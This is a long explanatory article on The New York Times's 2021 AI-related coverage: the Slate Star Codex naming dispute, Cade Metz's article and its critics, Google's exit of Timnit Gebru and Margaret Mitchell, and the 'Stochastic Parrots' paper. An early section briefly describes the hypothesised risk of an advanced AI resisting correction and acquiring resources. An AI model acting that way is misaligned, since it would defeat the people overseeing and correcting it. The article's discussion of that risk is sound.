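# The New York Times on AI in 2021: Slate Star Codex, Google's ethics team, "Genius Makers" and Ezra Klein

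## The rationalists, their best-known blog and the dispute over a name, to January 2021

In 2021 The New York Times published several accounts of people who build artificial intelligence and people who worry about it. Cade Metz, a technology reporter at the paper, wrote a disputed article on the blog Slate Star Codex. He also published *Genius Makers*, a history of deep learning, the training of many-layered artificial neural networks that underlies most current AI. The Times reported how Google parted with the leaders of its Ethical AI team, and Ezra Klein, who had just joined the paper, began interviewing people about AI. The dispute over Slate Star Codex began in 2020, over whether the Times should print the blogger's surname.

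Google's team worked on AI ethics, which deals with harms AI systems already do, such as bias, surveillance and misuse. A researcher in that field might measure how often a face-recognition program fails on dark-skinned women. Readers of Slate Star Codex who cared about AI leaned towards AI safety, which is work on keeping advanced AI under control and preventing catastrophe. In 2021 much of that work concerned machines that nobody had yet built. The two fields overlap, but mostly different people worked in them, and each side often thought the other had its priorities wrong.

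Many of those readers were rationalists, members of a community that grew up around blogs such as LessWrong and is devoted to reasoning better. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who started LessWrong in 2009, wrote there about probability, common errors of thought and the danger of advanced AI, and the fear of AI spread along with his other ideas. That fear concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and which might then become far more capable than its makers. Nobody knows how to make sure such a machine would pursue what people actually want, which is called the alignment problem. Having more resources and being impossible to switch off would probably help it reach any goal, so a machine with a slightly wrong goal might resist correction even if nobody had built it to be hostile. Sceptics mostly doubt that a machine could get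 that far ahead before people noticed the fault and fixed it.

Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist, first wrote for LessWrong under the name Yvain, according to a short biography on the EA Forum. The forum is a discussion site for effective altruism, a movement that overlaps with the rationalists and uses evidence and argument to find how to do the most good. Alexander launched Slate Star Codex in February 2013 and had published 1,557 posts there by the summer of 2020. He used his real first and middle names but left off his surname.

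Alexander's posts were long and included book reviews, discussions of medical research, and fiction. He often opened a post by telling readers how confident he was in it. "Meditations on Moloch" is about situations in which everyone acts sensibly but ends up worse off, and it treats the danger from AI as one of them. In 2013 he wrote a long rebuttal of neoreaction, an anti-democratic movement on the far right associated with the writer Curtis Yarvin. Other posts, on feminism and the culture wars, made him enemies. In March 2020 he reviewed the research on face masks and concluded that they probably protected the public from the coronavirus, when official American advice was against them.

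He had never worked in the tech industry, but many of his readers worked in it, including the investor Paul Graham. The psychologist Steven Pinker was an admirer. In a 2017 survey of effective altruists, Slate Star Codex was the fourth most common way respondents had first heard of the movement.

### From the first calls to the relaunch

The Times became interested in the blog after a reader told one of its reporters that it would make a good story, Alexander wrote in *Still Alive* (2021), the first post on his next blog. By the start of June 2020 Metz was calling people in the community, including the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who knew Metz from his reporting on Google's quantum computing. In *Pseudonymity as a trivial concession to genius*, written the day he learned that Slate Star Codex was gone, Aaronson recalled spending a couple of hours on the phone with Metz and then telling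 nervous rationalists, including Alexander, that the reporter meant well and that they should talk to him.

In the note he left where the blog had been, Alexander (2020) wrote that Metz had described the article to him as a mostly positive piece. It would cover the blog as a gathering place for people in tech that had been ahead of others on parts of the coronavirus story. Eight months later, after the article had come out and he had thoroughly disliked it, Alexander wrote in *Statement on New York Times Article* that the pitch had been about the blog's early warnings about the virus, but added that he did not know whether it was true. Aaronson, too, had expected a friendly article.

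Metz had also found the surname and said he would print it. Alexander objected. By his account, Metz answered that using real names was Times policy and that he could not change it. Late on Monday, June 22, after giving the paper about a day's warning, Alexander deleted every post and put up the note. "If there's no blog, there's no story," he wrote. The Daily Beast's *The Latest Squabble Inside The New York Times* quoted the line that week. He reasoned that if the paper went ahead anyway, it would at least have to discuss its own conduct. He accused it of doxxing him, which means publishing someone's identity or private details against their will, and asked readers to send polite complaints to a technology editor.

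About 513,000 people read the note. A petition asking the paper to leave out the name gathered more than 6,000 signatures within days and about 7,500 in all, including those of Pinker, the philosopher Peter Singer and the social psychologist Jonathan Haidt. Some readers cancelled their subscriptions, and some people in tech campaigned for others to stop giving the Times interviews. Alexander later apologised for parts of this. He wrote in *Still Alive* that the short notice must have looked like a bizarre ultimatum, and that he had directed hundreds or thousands of emails to the work inbox of one ordinary person.

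Eileen Murphy, the Times's head of communications, would not discuss an unpublished article, but said the goal in covering newsworthy or influential people was to give readers "all the accurate and relevant information we can". She declined to say whether the reporter had consulted an editor about the name, according to The Desk's *Popular science blog closes after New York Times journalist threatens to blow anonymity* (2020).

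The Daily Beast described a quarrel at the Times in an internal chat channel with more than 2,000 members. Staff from the technology and product teams asked why the paper was doxxing a blogger, and several colleagues replied that it wasn't, since doxxing means exposing people in order to get them harassed. A note on the law blog The Volokh Conspiracy, Reason's *Robby Soave on the New York Times / Slate Star Codex Controversy*, pointed out that naming him would have been legal. "Doxxing" has no clear definition beyond the narrowest cases, such as publishing someone's bank details.

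On July 9, The New Yorker published a long article by Gideon Lewis-Kraus, "Slate Star Codex and Silicon Valley's War Against the Media", ahead of the Times. The blogger de marco (2020), in *Scooped*, found that Alexander's readers on Reddit mostly liked it. Friedman, in *New Yorker Article on the Slate Star Codex Controversy*, called it perceptive and reasonably fair, and wrote that it mainly criticized the overreaction of some people in Silicon Valley. The article described Alexander, his readers and the dispute without giving his surname.

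Alexander restored the old posts that July with comments switched off. In September he reported that he had heard nothing from the Times either way. Meanwhile strangers were posting his surname on Twitter to harass him, and he decided he could not stay anonymous much longer. He left his job, got advice on his security and accepted an offer from Substack, a company that hosts paid newsletters. On January 21, 2021 he opened Astral Codex Ten there, with a post that ended, "My name is Scott Siskind, and I love all of you so, so much." He believed by then that the Times had dropped its article, but it came out on February 13.

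### Should the Times have named him?

Alexander's first argument was about his patients. In *Still Alive*, he explained that psychiatrists try to be blank so that a patient can see a distant father or an abusive boyfriend in them. One of his teachers had permanently removed a photograph of his own children from the office because a patient asked about it. Alexander argued that a patient who could read his doctor's daily thoughts on everything would know far too much.

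Not everyone who sympathised accepted this. Aaronson wondered whether psychiatry was short of doctors whose patients knew nothing about them, and what Freud or Jung would have thought of the rule. *The Framers and the Framed*, an essay on the blog The Scholar's Stage, treated it as obvious that nobody can be both a psychiatrist and the leader of an online community. It predicted that Alexander would eventually have to pick one, and said the choice was his.

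The argument about his job had a history behind it. In the early 2010s, by his account in *Still Alive*, he blogged under his real name. An interviewer for a psychiatry post found the blog and asked whether having one was unprofessional. He did not get that job or any other that year. He then deleted the blog and started again under the partial name, and the next year a hospital hired him. (His February statement is simpler and does not quite fit, since there he has been leaving off the surname since college.)

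Safety was another concern. Alexander had received death threats, and someone had called his clinic posing as an unhappy patient to get him fired. CoinDesk, a cryptocurrency news site that took his side, added that a regular commenter on the blog had been swatted, meaning that someone had made a false emergency call to send armed police to their home. In January, after the dispute had calmed down, Alexander played down the danger. He wrote that he did not think the people threatening him were capable of much, and that anonymity made him "feel safe and comfortable" but was probably not keeping him alive. He felt bad about having recruited so many people with stronger claims than that.

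He would not give up his claim that the Times should have had to show a public interest in naming him. As he saw it, the paper assumed that it could name him unless he proved serious harm. This seems to be the real disagreement, and more evidence about death threats would not have resolved it.

The paper's claim to be following a policy did not hold up well. Jackson (2020), in *Why is the New York Times threatening to reveal blogger Scott Alexander's true identity?*, wrote that its rules allow anonymous sources only as a last resort, but those rules are mainly for people who comment on somebody else's story, and Alexander was the subject of this one. Critics had a stronger counterexample in "Virgil Texas", a host of the socialist podcast Chapo Trap House. The Times had profiled the show earlier in 2020 and called him by that name, explaining that he lives and works under it. Hoonhout (2020),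 in *What an NYT reporter's doxing threat says about the paper's 'standards'*, concluded that there was no firm rule, which made it difficult to believe that the reporter had no choice. Four Times journalists wrote to Alexander to explain the paper's standards, and each explained them differently. Aaronson's example, the street artist Banksy, was weaker because, as a commenter under his post pointed out, the Times had reported in 2016 on scientists who thought they had identified him. Still, one clear exception is enough to show that editors had discretion over whether to print Alexander's surname.

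Jackson could not see how it was, but warned readers against deciding on Alexander's word alone while the Times stayed quiet. Metz gave a fuller defence in March 2024, when ZMD, a critic from the rationalist community, interviewed him for *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Slate Star Codex*. He argued that Alexander was influential and therefore worth writing about, and that a reporter leaves out facts about someone only for a very good reason, such as the person being in a war zone or in real danger. He said the ethics of psychiatry were Alexander's concern ("his issue, not mine"). He also said that the name was obvious, as he had found it in "less than five minutes", and that a newspaper that leaves out obvious things stops doing its job.

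Influence is a good reason to write about someone, but it doesn't explain what readers learn from the surname, which was ZMD's question. *Still Alive*, written three years earlier, also responds to the argument from influence. It says that most people with influence online never sought it, and that if writers lose their privacy because important people read them, no blogger's privacy is safe.

Alexander's surname was easy to find, so the claim that it took five minutes is harder to dismiss. Jackson needed about half an hour and thought many people would need five minutes. Gerard, in *CoinDesk's new scammer identity protection rule*, says the surname was never secret, since Alexander had used it in public for years and had put it on an academic version of material from the blog. Alexander admitted that his precautions were terrible.

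But all of these searchers started from the blog and looked for the man, whereas a patient would know his surname and have no idea that there was a blog. Alexander said he had tried to keep patients from finding the blog this way. He had even left old pages up under his full name so that a casual searcher would land on those. It is unclear whether this worked. One commenter on Aaronson's post reported that googling the real name brought up the blog at once, but another tried it and said it did not. A third suggested that the difference came from the middle name, since patients type only a first name and a surname, or "Dr" and a surname, and those searches turned up much less. These were quick tries by strangers in a week when people were already spreading the name, so they don't prove much. If the Times had published an article with his surname in it, anyone who looked up their psychiatrist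 would very likely have found it.

Metz's point weakens Alexander's argument about people who hated the blog but doesn't answer his argument about patients and employers. People who hated the blog could already find its author, as the call to the clinic shows, so the Times would have saved them a few minutes' work, though it would also have told many more people where to look. Patients and employers could have learned of his connection to the blog for the first time from the Times. And if any curious reader could find the surname in five minutes, readers would not have lost much if the Times had left it out.

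By February 2021 Alexander had published his full name himself, so the Times could no longer reveal it. He had also left the job he was afraid of losing and was setting up his own practice, which was not taking readers of the blog as patients.

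## The February article and the replies to it

Metz's article, "Silicon Valley's Safe Space", came out on Saturday, February 13, 2021. This account relies on the passages that critics and defenders quoted in their replies. Robby Soave reproduced the first five paragraphs in a fierce attack for Reason, *What The New York Times' Hit Piece on Slate Star Codex Says*. Those paragraphs introduce Slate Star Codex as a homely-looking blog by a Bay Area psychiatrist and as the "epicenter" of the rationalists. Metz called its style erudite, funny, strange and "astoundingly verbose". He quoted the economist David Friedman, a regular commenter, who praised the civil conversation there among people ranging from communists to anarcho-capitalists. Metz added that the voices "also included white supremacists and neo-fascists" and that, according to Friedman, only "social justice warriors" struggled to be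 heard.

Metz called the blog "a window into the Silicon Valley psyche", and he thought that psyche mattered because technology companies and their leaders make decisions that affect millions of people. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, told him the blog was essential reading among "the people inventing the future". Paul Graham, who founded the start-up accelerator Y Combinator, had endorsed it, and Patrick Collison, chief executive of the payments company Stripe, read it. The investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz followed it on Twitter, though that is much weaker evidence of the blog's influence.

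Metz also connected the rationalists to people building AI. He wrote that Shane Legg and Demis Hassabis, founders of the AI laboratory DeepMind, shared the fear that AI might turn against humanity, and therefore felt "among the only ones who were prepared to build it" safely. Aaronson (2021), in *A grand anticlimax*, complained that this made a concern about safety sound "vaguely sinister". He also disliked the description of Yudkowsky as a "polemicist and self-described AI researcher", since recognised experts such as Stuart Russell credit Yudkowsky with a central part in starting the field of AI safety. Still, Metz had noticed that people who thought AI could turn on humanity were setting up companies to build it, an oddity that deserved readers' attention.

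Aaronson concluded that the article's underlying thesis was that rationalism is a "gateway drug" to dangerous beliefs. He had told Metz about people who moved away from such beliefs, including readers whom Alexander had talked out of voting for Trump, but the article included none of this. It also left out the rationalists' early warnings about the coronavirus, which Metz had mentioned to both Aaronson and Alexander as a reason for the story.

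The critics disagreed about the extremists. Soave thought Metz had come nowhere near proving his point. The best support he could find was a link from the blog to that of Nick Land, a British philosopher whose writings white nationalists have taken up, and Aaronson said the link predated Land's turn to neoreaction. The economics writer Noah Smith also attacked the article, in his newsletter Noahpinion (2021), but he assumed there were Nazis in the comments and thought Alexander should have banned them long ago.

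### Alexander's four objections

Alexander replied by the next day with a statement about four of the article's claims. The claim that drew the most comment concerned Charles Murray, a political scientist whose writing on race and intelligence has often set off protests at universities. Metz wrote that in one post Alexander had "aligned himself with" Murray, whom he described as having linked race to I.Q. in "The Bell Curve". In the next sentence, Metz wrote that Alexander had pointed out in another post Murray's belief that Black people "are genetically less intelligent than white people".

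Alexander sided with Murray in a post about poverty, "Three Great Articles On Poverty, And Why I Disagree With All Of Them". He sorted views on the subject into quadrants and wrote that Murray was the only public figure he could think of in his own. Both men doubted that "the 55 year old Kentucky trucker can be taught to code". Murray's answer was a basic income guarantee, a regular payment that people get whether or not they work, and Alexander said he supposed it was his too. The blog Assistant Village Idiot (2016) copied the paragraph in May of that year with the same wording, so Alexander did not tidy it up later for his defence. The copy also includes his admission that he favours a basic income only because he has no better ideas. He was pessimistic about what money could do, too. In a follow-up the next month, Slate Star Codex's *Three More Articles On Poverty, And Why They Disagree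 With Each Other* (2016), he discussed Swedish lottery winners, whose winnings made neither them nor their children healthier or better educated.

The paragraph about Murray mentions heredity but not race. Alexander wrote that neither he nor Murray "would dare reduce all class differences to heredity", which leaves room for heredity to explain some of them, and Aaronson called the position "hereditarian leftism". So Alexander overstates slightly when he says he agreed with Murray only on an "unrelated" matter. But class and race are different subjects, and readers of Metz's two sentences could not have guessed that the post was about giving poor people money.

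When ZMD raised this in the 2024 interview, Metz agreed that a writer can quote someone on one subject without sharing all their views. "It's also true that what I wrote was true," he added. He said that Alexander and the community often discussed "those areas", or danced around them, and that a lot of the reporting behind the story didn't appear in it. There may well have been such a pattern, but readers could judge only what Metz printed, and the poverty post is a bad example of the pattern.

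Matthew Yglesias found the choice odd because better examples were easy to find. His Slow Boring article *In defense of interesting writing on controversial topics* offers a post in which Alexander imagined that the Black Lives Matter campaign on Twitter had stopped serving police officers from ever harming an unarmed black person again. Alexander estimated that this would save 100 lives a year for 20 years, or 2,000 lives. Divided among five million participants, that came to 1/2,500 of a life each, about what a one-dollar donation to the Against Malaria Foundation saves. Plenty of Times readers would have hated that argument, and Metz could have quoted it without misleading anyone.

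Alexander next objected to Metz's statement that he had described "some feminists" as something close to Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. He wrote this in 2014 about a particular group whom he accused of bullying people until they were traumatised and suicidal. Some time before 2017, he crossed the line out and asked people to stop quoting it out of context. He was sure Metz had seen that version, because Metz had known of the blog for less than three years. "Some feminists" is literally accurate, and a reporter doesn't have to ignore a sentence because its author crossed it out. But Metz could have briefly mentioned what provoked the comparison and that Alexander had struck it out.

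The dispute over women in technology had more substance. Alexander denied being a bad ally to them. He believes women are scarce in the industry mainly because they lose interest early, not because companies openly discriminate. High-school computer science classes are already about 80% male, he wrote, the same as big technology companies. He also quoted an old post of his that found "no average gender difference in ability". Elizabeth Spiers, in *My New Band Is*, the most personal defence of the article, objected to the phrase "lose interest". She argued that other people discourage girls, that girls have few role models, and that they suffer more for failing, which matters because learning to program consists largely of failing and trying again. Alexander's figure, if it is right, shows that most of the gap opens before any company hires anyone. It doesn't explain why, which was Spiers's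 point, or rule out unfair treatment later.

In the same part of the article, Metz made what looks like a plain mistake. He connected a post by Alexander with the memo that got James Damore fired from Google, and wrote that Damore attributed the low number of women in technical jobs to "biological differences, not anything else". Soave, crediting the journalist Jesse Singal, pointed out that the memo has qualifications such as "may in part explain". Aaronson was therefore too generous when he wrote that the article contained no false statements and misled only by insinuation.

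Finally, Alexander objected that Metz had tied him to right-wing figures in Silicon Valley such as the investor Peter Thiel. He said he had met Thiel once, at a party, where they spoke for about two sentences, and had never met the others. He said he had written 30,000 words condemning one of them, and the two had since exchanged emails about how unfair that was. He described himself as a Democrat who had voted for Elizabeth Warren in the primary, as far as he could remember, and then for Joe Biden.

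Soon afterwards Topher Brennan posted, and later deleted, screenshots of an email that Alexander had apparently written in 2014. Eric Newcomer, a technology journalist who defended the article, described them in *Weekend reading*. Newcomer thought they showed that Alexander's strategy was to quietly embrace reactionaries while keeping his distance in public. They also suggested that he might believe in "human biodiversity", a theory of inherited differences between groups that many people regard as racism under a new name. The email's writer begged that nobody ever be told. Brennan told Newcomer the screenshots were "100% real". Alexander declined to comment, and when Newcomer asked whether he had said anything about the email, he answered, "No."

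The email came to light after the article, so Metz can't have relied on it. It makes his suspicion that Alexander held back some of his views look more reasonable, but it doesn't change what the poverty post was about.

### How many people in technology read it?

Smith mainly disputed the idea that the blog showed how Silicon Valley thinks. He had three rough measures of its readership: a Reddit user's 2016 estimate of 3,400 regular readers, about 7,500 signatures on the petition, and about 8,000 responses to the blog's own 2020 survey. He multiplied the largest by four to get 32,000 readers, equal to about 8.3% of the Bay Area's roughly 387,000 technology workers. Smith offered this percentage as a maximum.

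The multiplier of four is a guess, since nobody knows what share of readers fill in a long survey. But Smith also overestimated by counting every reader as a Bay Area technology worker, when only about 40% of those who answered the survey worked in the computer industry. If only one reader in ten answered, the blog had 80,000 readers, of whom 40%, or 32,000, worked in the industry, and the result is 8.3% again. That figure still includes programmers who read the blog in London or Bangalore. So Smith was probably right that most people in the industry never read it regularly.

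We can't learn much from this about the people in charge. Metz had named five founders and investors, who would barely change Smith's count of 32,000 even if they had all read every post. Smith recognized this limitation and asked whether the small share of the industry that read the blog was unusually powerful. He granted that Altman and Graham were big fans, but wrote that he knew quite a few venture capitalists and had never heard them use the blog's jargon, so he wanted much more evidence.

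Newcomer was mainly concerned with the industry's leaders. He agreed with most of what Smith and Yglesias had written and didn't think it conflicted with the article as much as they did. He argued that most technology workers are ordinary Democrats, but that a few very rich men run the companies and don't spell out their politics. He wanted to know where Thiel and Andreessen stood on liberal democracy, and whether they shared the hostility toward the press shown by Balaji Srinivasan, an investor close to Thiel. Until they answered, he thought, reporters would keep looking for clues in a blog that some of these leaders read. That explains why a reporter would be curious about the blog, but it doesn't justify inferring a reader's politics from what he reads. In 2024 Metz himself offered better evidence of the blog's influence. Slate Star Codex came up in OpenAI's newly published response to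 a lawsuit by Elon Musk.

Smith's evidence on politics covers people slightly higher up in the industry than his count of readers does. In 2020 the internet industry gave 92% of its political donations to Democrats, and he cited surveys in which technology entrepreneurs scored lower on racial resentment than the average Democratic voter. But averages can't show what a handful of investors believe.

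Yglesias thought the article's logic was faulty regardless of the numbers. In his summary, the argument was that influential people in Silicon Valley like the blog and the blog contains posts on race and gender that progressives dislike, so Silicon Valley is a hotbed of racism and sexism. By that reasoning, he argued, much of American journalism would be one too, since Ross Douthat and Ezra Klein read the blog and David Brooks had quoted Alexander in the Times. Yglesias also thought Metz had missed effective altruism, the most radical thing about these people. Its followers consider most of what Americans give to, including their churches, poor value compared with malaria nets and vitamin A.

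Kelsey Piper, a Vox journalist and a rationalist, had suggested ways to find out whether the blog pushed its readers to the right. In the article, Metz wrote that she thought it could be unfair to discuss both critics and supporters, and that she wanted him to "somehow prove statistically which side was right". Piper told ZMD that she and Metz had been discussing whether Slate Star Codex was a "gateway" into right-wing extremism. She said she had told him that journalists should work out what is true, not just quote one person on each side, and had proposed that he look at the blog's annual survey, surveys of other groups, or traffic to right-wing sites. Metz said his paraphrase was fair and that he had checked everything with her before publication. He may have checked it, but the article left out the question she was answering, which made her sensible suggestion seem eccentric.

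### Was it revenge?

Alexander believed the Times had misrepresented him to punish him for embarrassing it. He wrote that people "in the know" had warned him to expect this, and he suspected the paper had pressured Metz into it. He asked readers not to cause Metz any trouble.

Spiers, who had subscribed to his new blog, found the theory absurd. She co-founded Gawker, a site that Thiel spent $10 million to put out of business, and she was open about that history. She wrote that a reporter on a story like this is probably working on six others, and that the Times had no reason to feel threatened by a blog most of its staff had never heard of. In 17 years in journalism, she had seen an editor commission a piece in order to be negative only once, for a gossip item at a tabloid. When she edited The New York Observer, its owner, Jared Kushner, asked her for hit pieces and she refused. She conceded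 that the article was short and that "sometimes brevity leads to oversimplification".

Tanner Greer, in *The Framers and the Framed*, counted seven questions in the quarrel and complained that people kept using the answer to one as the answer to another. The questions included whether the Times should have named Alexander, whether the article misrepresented him and why, and whether West Coast institutions ought to replace East Coast ones. Alexander and Spiers make this mistake in their exchange. Alexander shows that the Murray passage is misleading and treats this as a sign of malice, while Spiers makes a good case against malice but says little about the passage.

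Greer thought the article misrepresented the blog, but not out of revenge. In his view, reporters rely on their idea of the story both when they decide what to look into and when they cut their findings to fit the page. A hurried reporter who expects an internet subculture to be full of angry reactionaries will find some. Greer suspected that the Times made this worse, and quoted a former editor there who remembered colleagues planning "the narrative" for their subjects up to a year ahead. But that editor had joined in 2004, and Greer had no evidence that this happened with the article about the blog. He also didn't think innocent motives excused much, because a profile that is routine for a Times reporter may be the first thing people find about its subject for the rest of his life.

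He also pointed out that rationalists had taken The New Yorker's criticism calmly, which suggests they could tolerate a critical article. The comparison is imperfect because The New Yorker had left out the surname.

The defenders asked people to consider how things looked to Metz. According to the article, after Alexander took down the blog, Metz woke to a torrent of online abuse, and readers of the blog shared his address and phone number on Twitter. Alexander had written in *Still Alive* that contacts in the news business thought reporters might have taken the deletion as a sign that he had something to hide. Will Wilkinson wrote a long defence of the Times that Newcomer admired, and criticised Alexander for alternating between admitting that he had overreacted and defending the overreaction. When Newcomer asked Metz about the critics, Metz replied, "If you have read it, read it again."

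### Alexander and the rationalists since

Aaronson had doubted that the article would do lasting harm, and he was right about Alexander's standing as a writer. In 2025 Alexander co-wrote "AI 2027", a detailed scenario of how AI might develop up to 2027, with the AI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and others. In a 2026 article for Harper's, Sam Kriss called him "a titanic figure" among the rationalists, with readers who meet regularly in about two hundred cities. Kriss thought Alexander could easily have started a suicide cult, but found him "almost comically gentle" in person. In 2021 Aaronson wrote that he would probably never truly join the rationalists, but he later did, and explained why in a post called *Guess I'm A Rationalist Now*.

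The Times covered the community again in July 2025, when it reported on the Zizians, a small group that had split from the rationalists and whose members are accused of several killings. Yudkowsky told the paper that early rationalists had thought it important to tolerate weird people, and that some of those "turned out to be genuinely crazy". On August 4 Metz published "The Rise of Silicon Valley's Techno-Religion", about Lighthaven, a former hotel in Berkeley that serves as the rationalists' headquarters. He called it "a temple to the pursuit of artificial intelligence", as quoted in The Nerd Reich's *Tech cult compound rises in Berkeley*. Greg Epstein, a Harvard chaplain, told him it would not take much more for the group to count as a cult.

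This time one complaint was that Metz had been too kind. SFist's *NYT Gives Some Slightly Better PR to Berkeley Rationalist Group* (2025) found it strange that he had left out the Zizians. Rationalists objected to the religious language, and in *My Interview With Cade Metz on His Reporting About Lighthaven*, ZMD (2025) asked him why he had written of their "near-religious concerns" about AI when "concerns" would have done. Metz had gone further in an audio commentary, saying that there was no hard evidence that AI would soon match the human brain and that the claim was "an argument based on faith".

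ZMD answered with measurements by METR, an organisation that tests AI models, showing that the length of task the models could complete was doubling every seven months. Metz replied that trends sometimes stop and that METR had also found AI tools slowing programmers down. Both are fair reasons to doubt a forecast, but a forecast based on measurements isn't faith, even if it turns out to be wrong. ZMD also brought up Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning who puts the danger to humanity above 50% and almost certainly didn't get the idea from rationalist blogs. Metz, who had broken the story of Hinton's departure from Google, said that many of Hinton's students disagreed with him.

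## Google dismisses the leaders of its Ethical AI team

Six days after Metz's article on Slate Star Codex, Google dismissed Margaret Mitchell, who had led its Ethical AI team with Timnit Gebru. Gebru had left in December 2020 after a dispute over a paper about large language models, which are AI systems trained on large amounts of text to predict and produce language. Google used such models in its search engine and was building bigger ones, so its ethics researchers were criticising a technology the company depended on.

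Gebru was already one of the best-known people in AI ethics. She had co-written a 2018 study showing that face-recognition software misidentified dark-skinned women up to 35% of the time but hardly ever misidentified white men. She had also complained publicly about how Google treated its Black employees.

### How Gebru left

In November 2020, Gebru's manager's manager called her to a meeting with less than three hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by November 27. Google would also have accepted removing its employees' names from the paper, she told Bloomberg in an interview published in the Los Angeles Times as *Google AI ethicist says she was fired after challenging company on diversity* (2020). She asked who had objected and why, and learned that her manager could read her a confidential document but that she could not be told who had written it. She then told Megan Kacholia,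 a vice president, that she would plan to resign after a transition period unless there was more discussion.

Meanwhile Gebru wrote to an internal mailing list for women at Google Brain, one of the company's AI research groups, where colleagues were drafting a document about how few women Google had hired that year. She told them to "stop writing your documents because it doesn't make a difference" and suggested finding ways to pressure the company from outside. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* has the full text. The day after she sent it, Google told her that it could not meet her demands and respected her decision to leave, effective immediately. It added that parts of her email were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". On December 2 she announced on Twitter that Google had fired her.

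Google has always maintained that she resigned. Jeff Dean, the head of its AI division, wrote to staff that she had demanded the names of everyone consulted about the paper, and had said that otherwise she would leave and "work on an end date". So both sides agree that she raised the possibility of leaving. But "fired" describes her departure better, because she offered to agree on a leaving date rather than resigning on the spot, and Google's complaint about her message to the list would be irrelevant if she had already resigned.

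Dean and Gebru also disagree about how the paper went through review. Dean wrote that reviewers got it a day before the deadline, when the rule was two weeks, and that it went to the conference before they had answered. Gebru wrote that she had sent it to more than 30 researchers and had told the public relations and policy staff about it before starting, and that in two months those staff had only asked her for updates. Both accounts could be true, since Dean was describing the formal review and Gebru mostly the informal one. Lateness might explain why the reviewers were annoyed, but not why Gebru couldn't read and answer their objections.

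### "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots"

The paper appeared in March 2021 with four names on it. In the slides for a later talk, *On the dangers of stochastic parrots*, Bender (2022) credits seven people. The three not named in the published version worked at Google. Mitchell signed the paper as "Shmargaret Shmitchell" and gave her affiliation as "The Aether".

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) mostly gathered earlier research into an argument against making language models ever larger. It began with energy use. By one estimate, training a translation model had released 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about five tonnes a year for an average person. The 284 tonnes included an automated search through many designs for the model, so the figure is far too high for an ordinary training run. A single run of BERT, a much-used Google model,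 took about as much energy as a flight across the United States. In one case, $150,000 of computing raised a standard translation score by only 0.1 points. Bender and colleagues asked whether people in the Maldives should suffer the climate effects of English-language models when nobody was building similar ones for their language, Dhivehi.

Dean's main objection was that the paper "ignored too much relevant research", including work on much more efficient models and on reducing bias. The printed version cites research on smaller and greener models, but its footnotes show that the authors were still working on it in January 2021, so we can't tell from it what was in the draft that Google rejected. The efficiency objection is a fair criticism of the 284-tonne figure. It does less to weaken another of the paper's points, that running a model may eventually use much more energy than training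 it. That point matters more now that people all over the world use chatbots every day.

The paper's section on training text is still sound. OpenAI collected the text for its model GPT-2 by following links from Reddit, where 67% of American users were men and 64% were aged 18 to 29. Women made up between 8.8% and 15% of the editors of Wikipedia, another common source. Filtering could skew the text further. The makers of one huge collection threw out every page containing any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them to do with sex, and so lost pages written by and for gay and transgender people. Models trained on such text picked up its prejudices. BERT, for example, associated phrases about disabled people with more negative words.

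Dean's other objection has some force here, though. Bender and her colleagues wrote only a few sentences about fine-tuning, which means training a finished model further on carefully chosen examples. Fine-tuning has since become one of the main ways companies control what chatbots say. It has greatly reduced openly abusive answers, though subtler bias is harder to find and remove. Still, Google asked for a retraction, whereas editors usually respond to gaps in a literature review by asking for revisions.

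Bender and colleagues also warned of "documentation debt", which builds up when a dataset is not properly documented and has grown too large to document later. Nobody can then check what the model learned from. Automatic checks of the model's output don't fully solve this, because the checking programs have faults too. One popular tool rated sentences as more toxic simply because they named a marginalised group. Bender and colleagues wanted developers to collect only as much text as they could document. The leading companies instead collected more than that and now disclose little about their training data, so the problem remains.

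The title comes from the paper's most famous argument, that a language model can't learn meaning because it gets only the forms of language, such as written words, and not the meanings paired with them. Bender and colleagues described it as "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probability, like a parrot with a random, or "stochastic", element. Readers find sense in the result because they are used to words coming from a person. As evidence, the authors cited experiments in which researchers removed accidental clues from tests of understanding and found that the models' success had depended on them. They worried that researchers chasing high scores were being led "down the garden path".

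This part of the argument is out of date. It assumes that nobody can get from form to meaning, but people wrote the training text about a real world, and a program may need to represent some of that world to predict the text well. The premise no longer holds either, because developers now also train models on images and on whether their code runs or their answers are correct. Language models kept getting better, as METR's measurements showed, and they now write large programs and prove theorems. People can still argue about whether to call this understanding, but "haphazardly" is the wrong word for it, and larger models were not a dead end.

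The warning about readers doesn't depend on any of that. In 2017 Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his "good morning" on Facebook into "attack them". The translation was fluent, so it contained no sign of the mistake. Bender and colleagues also expected people to use such models to write term papers, as students have since done, and to fill extremist message boards with invented supporters.

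### Protest, and Mitchell's dismissal

Hundreds of Google employees published an open letter within a day or so of Gebru's announcement. By December 10, CJR's *Google silences and then fires a Black artificial-intelligence expert* (2020) counted more than 1,200 employees and 1,500 academics in protest. The letter eventually had about 2,700 signatures from employees and more than 4,300 from academics and other supporters. (In January, Kahn (2021), in *Google takes action against another outspoken A.I. ethics researcher*, gave a lower total of close to 6,000, with the same number of employees.)

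The Ethical AI team sent management its own demands on December 16. *Google workers escalate fight over ouster of top A.I. researcher* (Eidelson and Bergen, 2020) reports that the team wanted apologies from Dean and Kacholia, a public commitment to academic integrity, an offer to Gebru to return in a higher position, and Kacholia's removal from the team's reporting line. Around the same time, Google told its researchers to strike a positive tone on "sensitive" topics, VentureBeat reported, and some academics pledged to stop reviewing papers by Google staff.

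Mitchell criticised the company openly. On January 19, 2021, she mocked a planned meeting between Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, and leaders of historically Black colleges. The same day, it emerged that Google had locked her out of her account. Google said its systems had locked it automatically after someone "exfiltrated thousands of files" through an account and shared them with several accounts outside the company. A source told Axios' *Scoop* (2021) that she had been using scripts, or small automatic programs, to search her own messages for examples of discrimination against Gebru.

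She was still locked out on February 18, when Google put Marian Croak in charge of a new centre for responsible AI that absorbed the Ethical AI team. Several members of the team had learned of the change from a Bloomberg report the night before. Croak, a senior Black engineer with more than 200 patents, was known for her work on internet phone calls and had not worked on AI ethics. In *Marian Croak’s vision for responsible AI at Google* (Moghadam, 2021), she called the field polarised and hoped for a "more diplomatic" conversation.

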